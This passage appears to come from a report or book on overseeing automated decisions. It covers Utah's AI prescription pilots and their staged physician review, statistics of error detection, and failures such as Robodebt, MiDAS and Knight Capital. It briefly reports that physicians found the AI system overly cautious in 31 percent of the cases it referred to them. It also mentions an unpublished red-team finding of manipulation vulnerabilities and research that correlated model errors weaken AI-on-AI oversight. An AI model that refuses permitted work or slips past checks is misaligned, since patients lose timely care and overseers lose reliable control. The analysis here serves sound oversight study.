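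In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that a model's confidence was little help in choosing which cases to give to people. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly answered 68.9 percent of 1,586 questions on science, long documents, deception and other subjects. Using confidence to decide when to take people's answers instead raised this only to 69.3 percent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so a perfect choice of cases would have gained 8.9 points. Routing by confidence gained less than a twentieth of that, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

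People also did worse than the model on the questions where it was least confident, getting 28.4 percent right by themselves against its 37.7 percent. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised their score to 38.3 percent, mostly because they adopted its correct suggestions, not because they caught its errors. These were online participants answering some very hard questions, and specialists would probably do better in their own field. But a machine often has low confidence in a case because information is missing or contradictory, and that would make the case harder for a specialist too. If doctors got 4 percent of the complicated renewals wrong instead of 2 percent, dividing the work would produce 58 mistakes, more than the system makes alone.

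Unusual cases are even harder to route, because the machine may be confident when it lacks the decisive fact. For example, a system with no information that a patient is pregnant has no basis for flagging a renewal. Fixed rules help. Legion Health, another company with a pilot in Utah, uses a renewal system that must ask about or watch for certain dangers and pass the patient to a clinician if it finds one. These dangers include suicidality, mania, pregnancy and severe side effects, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, and any patient can ask for a human review. A clinic also needs to check a random sample of the cases its system was confident about, because having doctors review only the doubtful ones wouldn't show how often the system is confidently wrong.

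### Rationing a reviewer's overrides

A doctor may have time to intervene in only a few cases. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out how someone with a limited number of overrides should use them. In their model, a caseworker assigns scarce housing by a rule that favours the most vulnerable household, but can sometimes see that another household would benefit more.

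The caseworker should override only when the gain exceeds the value of saving the override for later. With two decisions and one override left, that value is the average gain from having the override available for the last decision. If the rule is already right half the time, and an override would gain 10 points on average in the other half, that average is 5 points, so the caseworker should use the override now only for a gain of more than 5 points. The threshold falls as fewer decisions remain, because an unused override is worth nothing at the end.

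Their main theorem shows that multiplying every gain by the same amount doesn't change how often the caseworker should override. That depends on how unevenly the gains are spread across cases. The caseworker should wait for the best cases if a few offer enormous gains, but waiting achieves little when most gains are similar. A doctor who can review 20 renewals a day should therefore save some reviews for later cases if a few mistakes could be fatal, but has less reason to do so if nearly every mistake would cause only a short delay.

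Records from homelessness services in St Louis fit parts of the model. Caseworkers overrode the usual assignments more often when places had recently become free. They also did so more often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain this. The model assumes that caseworkers know how much each override will help and never make things worse. But most of the bail judges who overruled a risk score did make things worse, so a clinic should find out whether its doctors' overrides help before it decides how to ration them.

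### Utah's staged pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Under such a waiver, Doctronic began renewing prescriptions with AI in January 2026, which licensing law otherwise reserves for clinicians. The system confirms the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label, checks a pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent tests. It then recommends a renewal or passes the patient to a physician. It covers about 190 drugs for common conditions, but can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

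The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after the renewal has gone out. In the third phase, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the pilot goes from level 5, where the doctor approves each action, straight to level 7, where the doctor learns of it later.

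Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a less strict second phase than the signed agreement does. In its version, the company checks 10 percent of cases, which would mean about 100 reviews instead of the agreement's 1,000, and therefore much less evidence before the final phase.

The state has since made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office's approval. This is an improvement because a system that handles blood pressure tablets well may handle blood thinners badly, and the original 250 cases, spread over 190 drugs, would have averaged fewer than two per drug.

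In October 2026 Utah began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI can diagnose mild or moderate acne in adults and issue new prescriptions for creams and gels. The pilot's stages involve fewer patients than Doctronic's, even though starting a treatment requires more judgment than continuing one (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). However, the medicines are less dangerous than those in Doctronic's pilot.

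| | Doctronic: renewals | Legion: psychiatric renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve every case first | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physicians check a sample | 5–10 percent a month | Monthly | Weekly |
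| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98 percent, then over 99 percent | At least 95 percent |

The state describes pilots like Nolla's somewhat differently. It says two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and a monthly audit must cover at least 10 percent of cases at the end. The system must also never miss a "hard stop", a rule that prevents it from prescribing to, for example, someone who is pregnant.

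### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor may need to change the dose, look for side effects or new drug interactions, and ask whether the medicine still works. Without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

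State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they replied that physicians were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This is a good answer to the fear of immediate harm, but the board had also objected to where the pilot was heading, and physicians were to approve every renewal only in its first phase.

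The evidence from before the launch was limited. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2 percent. The company's founders co-wrote the study, which did not test renewals. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out in March that there was little evidence of the system's performance and no plan for independent evaluation.

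### Doctronic's first results

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician. Physicians who reviewed the recommended renewals agreed with 91 percent of them. In the remaining 9 percent they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. Either the first or the second physician agreed with the AI in 97 percent of the recommended renewals.

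Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and the 97 percent figure probably overstates agreement with the AI. The second physician examined only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Second physicians would probably have objected to some of the approved renewals if they had examined those too. Both figures are below the 98 percent that Legion needs to leave its first stage, though the two companies treat different conditions and may count agreement differently.

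The same numbers give an estimate of how often the physicians' vetoes were wrong. The second physician would have approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first held up. By the second physician's standard, most of the vetoes were therefore wrong, which fails the human correction condition. They would still reduce harm if an unsafe renewal were more than twice as harmful as a delay, which is plausible when the missing information is a blood test. The estimate is rough because the second physician could be wrong too.

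TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians also considered the system overly cautious in 31 percent of the cases it passed to them, or nearly 9 percent of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. Under the threshold rule, this would let the system keep cases with a higher chance of error. The state said it was in no hurry to reduce overcaution, which is sensible while nobody knows how much harm the extra approvals would do.

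The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports, without giving details, that an outside red team (testers who deliberately try to make a system misbehave) found potential vulnerabilities when a user tries to manipulate the system. The Office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the release of controlled substances. But reviews of ordinary patients' cases show little about how the system handles a patient who lies to get a drug, so the red team's work covers a danger that the agreement rates miss.

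In July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but a month later the pilot was still in its first phase. The state has removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, used for headaches, and flecainide, used for irregular heartbeats. It has also begun an independent review. The pilot's first term ran to October 2026. The Office can extend it, but its published account of the pilots does not include a decision on an extension.

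### What a clean record proves

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the Office. Under the rule of three, if nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence.

The rule estimates the highest rate of harm that is still plausible after a clean record. If each case has a probability *r* of causing harm, the chance of no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *r* ≈ 3/*n*. For 250 cases, that rate is 1.2 percent, so a system with no harm in its first 250 renewals could still harm 120 patients in every 10,000. A clean record for Nolla's first 100 patients could rule out only rates above 3 percent, and one for its first 500 only rates above 0.6 percent. To show that harm is rarer than one case in 1,000, a company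 would need about 3,000 clean cases.

Even these limits are too favorable to the system during the first phase, because a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the patient. A clean record shows that the system and the physician are reasonably safe together. To learn how safe the system is alone, the state has to count the mistakes that would have reached patients without the physician.

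The rule also assumes that all the cases involved the same system and the same kind of patient. A software update or a new drug on the list makes the earlier cases less informative. The rule further assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. A patient who falls because of a blood pressure tablet may go to another hospital, where nobody knows that an AI renewed the prescription.

The agreement thresholds have similar limits. Legion can pass its first stage with four disagreements in 250 cases, an agreement rate of 98.4 percent. But it could have so few disagreements by chance even if physicians would disagree with nearly 4 percent of its decisions in the long run. The second stage, with 1,000 more cases and a stricter threshold, is a much better test, but by then the prescriptions have gone out.

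### Agreement with physicians, and what happens to patients

A high rate of agreement between physicians and the AI is weaker evidence than good results for patients. In Doctronic's pilot, the physicians judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a kidney problem, the physician might approve the same unsafe dose, and their shared mistake would count as agreement. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation may also accept it out of automation bias.

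The state has worked on the first of these problems. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should depend on access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's slides for its medical board list better requirements for such records among the improvements to the pilot. The slides also report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair point in the system's defence, since no system can match every doctor when doctors differ. But two doctors who agree can both be wrong if they have the same incomplete information.

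Comparing the AI's decisions with physicians' decisions would miss some harms. Stanford Law School notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a visit, where they may find other problems. If the AI renews a prescription correctly and the patient skips the visit, physicians would record another agreement, even if a tumour goes unnoticed for another year. Agreement rates would also leave out some benefits, such as a stroke that a patient may avoid by getting tablets on time.

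The Utah Department of Commerce promised in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) to track whether patients take their medicines, along with safety and costs. Three months after launch, the Office had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. The state is right to check safety first, but it could then remove most of the human review before it knows whether patients are better off.

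But outcomes are slow to measure because serious harm is rare. Suppose that one renewal in 1,000 leads to a hospital admission when doctors decide. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a randomised trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group. A pilot with a few hundred patients is too small for this, so it has to start with agreement rates. Low agreement is a good reason to keep a system under close supervision, but high agreement should only allow the state to proceed to a larger study of outcomes.

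### Who evaluates the system

Physicians employed by the company have a reason to approve its product, even if each of them is honest. An evaluator with no stake in the result is more credible, but also needs medical knowledge and some power. In Utah, different bodies have held the knowledge and the power. The medical board has the knowledge but can only advise. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the pilot.

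The Office has responded by setting up a working group with the medical board and sending proposals to outside clinicians. It is still charged by the legislature with both protecting the public and fostering innovation. State officials say they have no interest in any company's financial success. That may be true, but the Office could still want its first and most famous pilot to succeed.

Independence also depends on who chooses the cases. Under Doctronic's agreement, the company sends the Office monthly reports with excerpts from a random sample of cases, and the Office says it verifies the key figures. The check would be stronger if the evaluator drew the sample from the complete log and decided each case before seeing the AI's answer. The evaluator should also be able to publish the findings without the company's approval. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's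 *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is a step towards this because it allows the company to share de-identified patient data with auditors that the state has vetted.

### When to return to closer supervision

A staged pilot should also be able to return to an earlier stage. In the group of pilots that includes Nolla's, automated prescribing pauses immediately and physicians go back to reviewing every case if there is a critical system failure, a data breach or severe harm to a patient. The company must report any such event to the state within 24 hours.

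If the state waits for severe harm, many patients may receive bad prescriptions before anyone connects one of them with an injury. The state could also set a limit on disagreements in the regular samples. If physicians check 200 renewals a month and normally disagree with 2 percent, they would expect four disagreements a month, and an alarm set at nine would go off by chance about once every four years. If the disagreement rate rose to 6 percent, the alarm would have about an 85 percent chance of going off in the first month. If it rose only to 4 percent, the chance would be about 40 percent, so a slow decline could continue for some months. The alarm works only if physicians still notice mistakes, which the heart-sound experiment gives reason to doubt.

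Small samples are also likely to miss rare faults. If a fault affects two renewals a month and physicians check a tenth of all renewals, they have about a 19 percent chance of seeing it in a given month. The state can partly compensate by watching for other signs, such as a rise in complaints or in renewals that pharmacists send back to a physician.

People should return to closer supervision when the system changes, before anything goes wrong. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company alters a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. After a major software update, or when the system begins handling a new kind of patient, the affected cases should return to the first phase. Utah now does this in effect by making each group of drugs qualify separately.

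A return to full review works only if there are enough doctors to do it. If a company handles 10,000 renewals a month and each review takes three minutes, doctors need 50 hours to check a tenth of them and 500 to check them all. Oskowitz hopes that automation will let doctors manage thousands more patients. A company that had cut its staff on that basis couldn't find three more full-time doctors at short notice, and would have to turn patients away or let the reviews become a formality.

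## How errors shared by many people change the calculation

Two systems can have the same average error rate but different patterns of error. One may make a steady number of unrelated mistakes every year, while the other makes very few until a serious failure harms a large part of the population at once.

### A million cases a year

Suppose an agency decides a million cases a year and its officials get 2 percent of them wrong, or 20,000. If the mistakes are independent, random variation largely cancels out. The total would typically change by only about 140 from one year to the next, so the agency could plan for almost exactly 20,000.

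Officials who decide a million cases a year and get 2 percent wrong make 20,000 mistakes. A machine that gets 1 percent wrong makes half as many, but each year it also has a 5 percent chance of developing a fault that makes it get another 30 percent of cases wrong for as long as it runs. If nobody stops it, the machine makes 310,000 mistakes in a year with the fault. Its expected total is then 10,000 plus 5 percent of 300,000, or 25,000 a year, which is worse than the officials' total.

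If someone stops the fault after a month, it wrongs 25,000 people instead of 300,000, and the expected total falls to 11,250. In general,

expected errors = *N* × (*e* + *p* × *f* × *t*),

where *N* is the number of cases, *e* the ordinary error rate, *p* the yearly chance of a fault, *f* the share of cases it wrongs and *t* the fraction of the year it runs. The machine loses its advantage when *p* × *f* × *t* reaches one percentage point. Here that happens when *t* is 0.01 / (0.05 × 0.3), or two-thirds of a year, so the break-even delay is eight months.

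| Who decides, and when the fault stops | Errors in a year with a fault | Expected errors per year |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | – | 20,000 |
| Machine, after one month | 35,000 | 11,250 |
| Machine, after eight months | 210,000 | 20,000 |
| Machine, not within the year | 310,000 | 25,000 |

Stopping the fault after one month instead of twelve prevents 13,750 expected errors a year, while removing all of the machine's ordinary mistakes would prevent only 10,000. Fast detection and stopping can therefore make automation the better choice, and an agency might do more good by paying for faster detection and stopping than for a more accurate model. Officials may have to take over while engineers repair the machine. If they took over for the other eleven months, that would add about 460 expected errors a year, which hardly changes the result.

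The tests described earlier mostly measure *e*. A trial of 10,000 cases can measure the ordinary error rate quite precisely without measuring the risk of a fault that has yet to occur. Years of use may not expose such a fault either, since a machine with a 5 percent yearly chance of a fault has a 60 percent chance of running for ten years without one. *t* is easier to estimate than *p*, because an agency can introduce a harmless fault and time how long its staff take to find it.

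The calculation also assumes that the harm builds up evenly. If the agency sent out a whole year's decisions in one night, stopping the machine the next morning would prevent none of that harm.

### When large losses count for more

Counting expected errors gives every wrong decision the same weight, whether it happens alone or with 300,000 others. A society might reasonably give more weight to errors that many people share. Suppose one wronged person in ten appeals, and the tribunal can hear 5,000 appeals a year. It can easily handle the 2,000 appeals that officials' mistakes produce. A fault that ran all year would add about 30,000, and some people would wait six years for a hearing. The same wrong decision would then do more harm because so many other people received it.

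If each shared error counts *k* times as much as an isolated one, the break-even delay in the example becomes 8/*k* months. For the machine to remain the better choice, a society that counted shared errors double would have to stop the fault within four months, and one that counted them eight times as much would have to stop it within one month.

Shared errors arguably deserve less weight in some cases. A person who wrongly loses a benefit is no better off if nobody else does, and may find it harder to get help, since no journalist will investigate and no law firm will organise a class action. Once an agency admits a shared fault, it can search its records for everyone affected and refund them all, whereas thousands of unrelated mistakes may never be discovered. If refunds undid three-quarters of the harm, *k* would be a quarter and the machine would be the better choice even if the fault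 lasted all year. It therefore makes more sense to set *k* by how the errors affect people than to apply the same penalty to every large failure.

Irreversible harm deserves the most weight. An agency can repay money, but it can't undo a death, and it may be unable to get someone's home back after an eviction. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when better information may arrive later, avoiding an irreversible step has extra value, even to someone who doesn't otherwise mind risk. An agency can apply this by delaying the consequences of its decisions. If it announces a debt but collects nothing until the person has had time to reply, it can still cancel the debt when it discovers a fault. If it instead takes the money from the next payment, some people will have missed their rent before it discovers the fault.

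### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a shared fault can continue after people have discovered it. Officials had targets for issuing debts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that the reported income was right or repay the difference in benefits.

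Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. Averaging her income over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Unless she could find her old payslips, the department would demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

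Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In 2014, the department's analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefit law, warned the same year that the method might not comply with it. The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. Robodebt would therefore have failed the first half of the two-part rule, and it isn't evidence of how often a well-tested machine develops a fault.

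The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. In that time the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The University of Sydney (2023) counts about 526,000 people.

Most of Robodebt's reviews of people's income happened after the scheme's faults were public. The royal commission that investigated the scheme concluded that its unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews before 2017 and nearly 929,000 afterwards. If officials had stopped the scheme at the beginning of 2017, they would have prevented about four-fifths of the reviews.

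The Administrative Appeals Tribunal overturned several averaged debts on appeal in 2016 and 2017. On 8 March 2017 it ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department didn't appeal, so no higher body considered the method, and the department kept using it for everyone else. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the manager responsible for appeals had the ruling but did not get legal advice on what it meant for the scheme.

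An appeal can correct one debt without changing the rule that produced it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency alert senior officials to tribunal decisions raising significant legal issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions. But even good reporting of appeals would have missed the people who never challenged their debts. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them.

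Other checks failed too. The department showed that it could stop the online system when it paused it in January 2017, but it used the pause to improve how the system worked and kept averaging. That year it also began to require a manual step before the system used an average to calculate a debt, but the person doing that step still applied the wrong rule. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported in April 2017 that the system complied with the law. Officials had misled the Ombudsman, and in 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one of them had done so corruptly.

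Lawsuits finally forced the government to act. In February 2019 a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated it within days. Government lawyers advised in March that she had good prospects of winning. A second woman, Deanna Amato, sued in June. The department took five months to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. The opinion arrived on 24 September and concluded that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The minister did not hear of it until 29 October, and on 19 November the government announced the end of debts based only on averaging.

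The government has since cancelled the debts and refunded the money. It paid about A$112 million in a settlement in 2021, and in June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved another of up to A$548.5 million. The new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of a relative or partner. The judge wrote that many deaths connected to these debts had been documented. Refunds can't reverse that harm, but action in 2017 might have prevented some of it.

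### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to decide unemployment claims and identify fraud. For nearly two years it accused people of fraud without an official judging their cases first. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a fault in importing data meant that the system often accused people on incomplete information. State auditors found that MiDAS also approved and paid benefits, then reversed the approvals, accused the recipients of misrepresentation and demanded the money back, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). People who sued the state also alleged that the software spread their earnings evenly over three months, much as Robodebt spread earnings over a year.

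The system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of these cases and found 93 percent of the accusations wrong. The state then began reviewing about 28,000 more. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had examined that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Testimony to the Maryland General Assembly cites a count of 40,195 cases that the algorithm decided alone, 85 percent of them wrongly, which would mean about 34,000 false findings.

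These error rates differ because the reviews covered different sets of cases, so none of them can be applied to all of MiDAS's decisions. Even the lowest is far too high for accusations that could lead to fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The system also found fraud more readily than people had. Michigan Public (2015) reports a law professor's complaint that MiDAS could send one claimant five or six notices about the same matter, then add a separate fraud finding for each.

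Appeals did little to stop MiDAS because many people learned of the accusation too late. The Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, a trade union's account of the audits, describes messages sent to obscure online accounts, often six months or more after the events in question. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the auditors found the agency's notices inadequate, so people could not appeal in time. Only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. These losses gave the agency strong evidence of a shared fault, but each judge could correct only the case at hand.

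The agency ended fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. By then, two professors had reported the system to the US Department of Labor, and claimants had begun to sue. That autumn, the agency said employees would check the system's findings (FOX 17, 2016). Checking new findings did not help people already accused, and the state was still reviewing old cases in 2017. Detection time is therefore only part of the delay, since victims also wait for the agency to find and correct their cases.

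Robodebt lasted about 52 months and MiDAS 22, compared with a break-even delay of eight months in the example. The example's figures are invented, and both systems were bad from the start, but the two cases are evidence against assuming that an agency will stop a fault within a month just because it can. In both cases the agency saved or collected money while the fault continued, and the people harmed had little influence.

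### Different organisations with the same model

Separate organizations can also share an error. If several employers use the same model to screen applicants, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be turned down by all of them. Suppose five employers each use their own reviewers, who wrongly reject 20 percent of good applicants. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, a good applicant has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being rejected by all five. If the employers replace the reviewers with one program that wrongly rejects only 10 percent, good applicants receive half as many wrongful rejections on average, but the chance of being rejected by all five rises to 1 in 10.

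The employers may also end up with worse recruits. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), studied two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human reviewer or an algorithm available to both. They proved that, under certain assumptions about ranking errors, each firm can do better by choosing a more accurate algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both can end up with worse recruits on average than if they had both kept their reviewers.

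For example, two firms might be hiring from three applicants, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. A human reviewer judges correctly 70 percent of the time, putting the outstanding applicant first, and otherwise ranks all three at random. The program works the same way but judges correctly 80 percent of the time. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked person left on its list.

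| | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant with its own reviewer | 48.5% | 45.7% |
| Firm's chance with the program | 52.3% | 46.7% |

Each firm does better with the program whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. But each then has a 46.7 percent chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, compared with 48.5 percent if both had kept their reviewers. One firm's reviewer may notice an applicant whom the other's overlooked, but the program gives both firms the same list.

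The result depends on the size of the program's lead. In this example, the firms would do better by sharing the program if it judged correctly more than 91 percent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem doesn't prove that a common model always reduces overall quality, but it is a reason to check whether one does. Even if sharing the program improved the average recruit, it wouldn't help a good applicant whom every firm rejected.

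Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. When the researchers tested the models on screening résumés, the effects on a simulated job market were in line with the theory.

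In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues similarly found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that models acting as judges favoured other models whose mistakes resembled their own. An agency that uses a second model to check the first may therefore catch fewer faults than it expects.

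Some of this agreement may come from badly written questions or incorrect answer keys, which would mislead any capable model. Not all models agree, either. The two university admissions models described earlier were built from slightly different past decisions, and they often ranked the same applicant quite differently. Organisations that train small models on their own records may make more varied decisions than those that buy access to the same few large models. The differences can be arbitrary for each applicant, but they give someone misjudged by one organisation a better chance with the next.

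### Human institutions share errors too

The calculation so far favours people by assuming that their mistakes are independent. In practice, officials attend the same courses and follow the same manuals, and many have the same prejudices. Over a million cases, a correlation of only 0.001 between errors in any two cases would raise the typical yearly variation in the officials' total from about 140 to about 4,400.

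Even without machines, many people can make the same irreversible error and be slow to stop it. For decades, doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) found that by 1970 there was already evidence that this was dangerous. It estimated that a proper review of that evidence might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the United Kingdom and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia. Campaigns to change the advice began only around 1990.

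People also caused much of the error in the automated cases. Robodebt began in 2015 as a manual programme in which staff used averaging, a year before the online system went live. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. A risk model helped choose whom to investigate, partly based on whether they were Dutch citizens. But officials decided that parents who had made small mistakes must repay their whole benefit, and the highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until 2019.

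A fair comparison therefore counts shared faults among people too. Suppose that in the million-case example officials have a 1 percent chance each year of receiving a bad instruction that causes errors in a further 10 percent of cases for a year. Their expected total rises from 20,000 errors to 21,000, and the machine's break-even delay rises from eight months to almost nine. If people were as prone to shared faults as the machine and equally slow to stop them, their total would be 35,000, and the machine would be better even if its fault ran all year.

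Machines still spread a fault faster and more completely than people do. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, note that machines do exactly as instructed and can work at a scale no person could. Before Robodebt, Australian officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the royal commission's text, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). At that rate, officials applying the same bad rule could not have wronged hundreds of thousands of people in four years. Some officials would also have departed from the rule. One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, noticed that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly, and told her superiors in early 2016.

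They did not act on her warning, so having people who notice a fault is not enough. Caetano and colleagues also point out that an organisation may not know how good its human decisions are unless it measures them. An agency that keeps its officials because their errors seem less connected should check that they are, for example by giving several officials the same files and counting how often they make the same mistake.

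Once someone decides to act, engineers can correct a faulty dosing table for every patient in a day, whereas health services had to persuade doctors, midwives and parents separately to put babies to sleep on their backs. A machine's fault can affect more people in a week than a bad habit among doctors would, but it can also end much sooner if the person who discovers it can get the system stopped.

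## How people stop a system that serves many

Suppose a pharmacist notices that the prescription system has renewed the same drug at twice the usual dose for six customers in one morning. The pharmacist can refuse to fill those six prescriptions, but protecting everyone else requires a signal that something is wrong, a person with the authority to act on it, a control that works, and a safe state for the system to enter. This protection fails if the pharmacist's call reaches a help desk that can't suspend anything, or if the control blocks new renewals but not the thousands already queued. It also fails if patients have no other way to get a drug they need every day, because officials will then hesitate to use the control at all.

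Engineers treat these links as separate requirements. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, sorted 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. Their categories include telling operators what the machine is doing, giving people an override and emergency control, and making a robot enter a safe mode when it fails. A system can meet every one of these on paper and still be hard to stop, because the links also take time:

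harm = rate of damage × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act).

The faulty dosing entry in the first section affected 3,000 patients in a week, or about 430 a day. Suppose staff took five days to notice it, a day and a half to agree on a suspension and half a day to carry it out. An instant switch would have spared about 210 patients, but noticing the fault in half the time would have spared more than 1,000. Like the earlier calculation about delay, the formula assumes that damage builds up steadily. It also assumes that the damage ends when the system stops, which isn't always true.

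### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the stockbroker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning.

In late July Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and kept sending them until it had filled the order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades, without testing whether Power Peg would still stop once it had filled an order.

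When the market opened on 1 August, seven of Knight's servers worked correctly, but the eighth sent orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, it would have lost about $50 million if it had stopped after five minutes. This is only a rough estimate, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight sold the shares.

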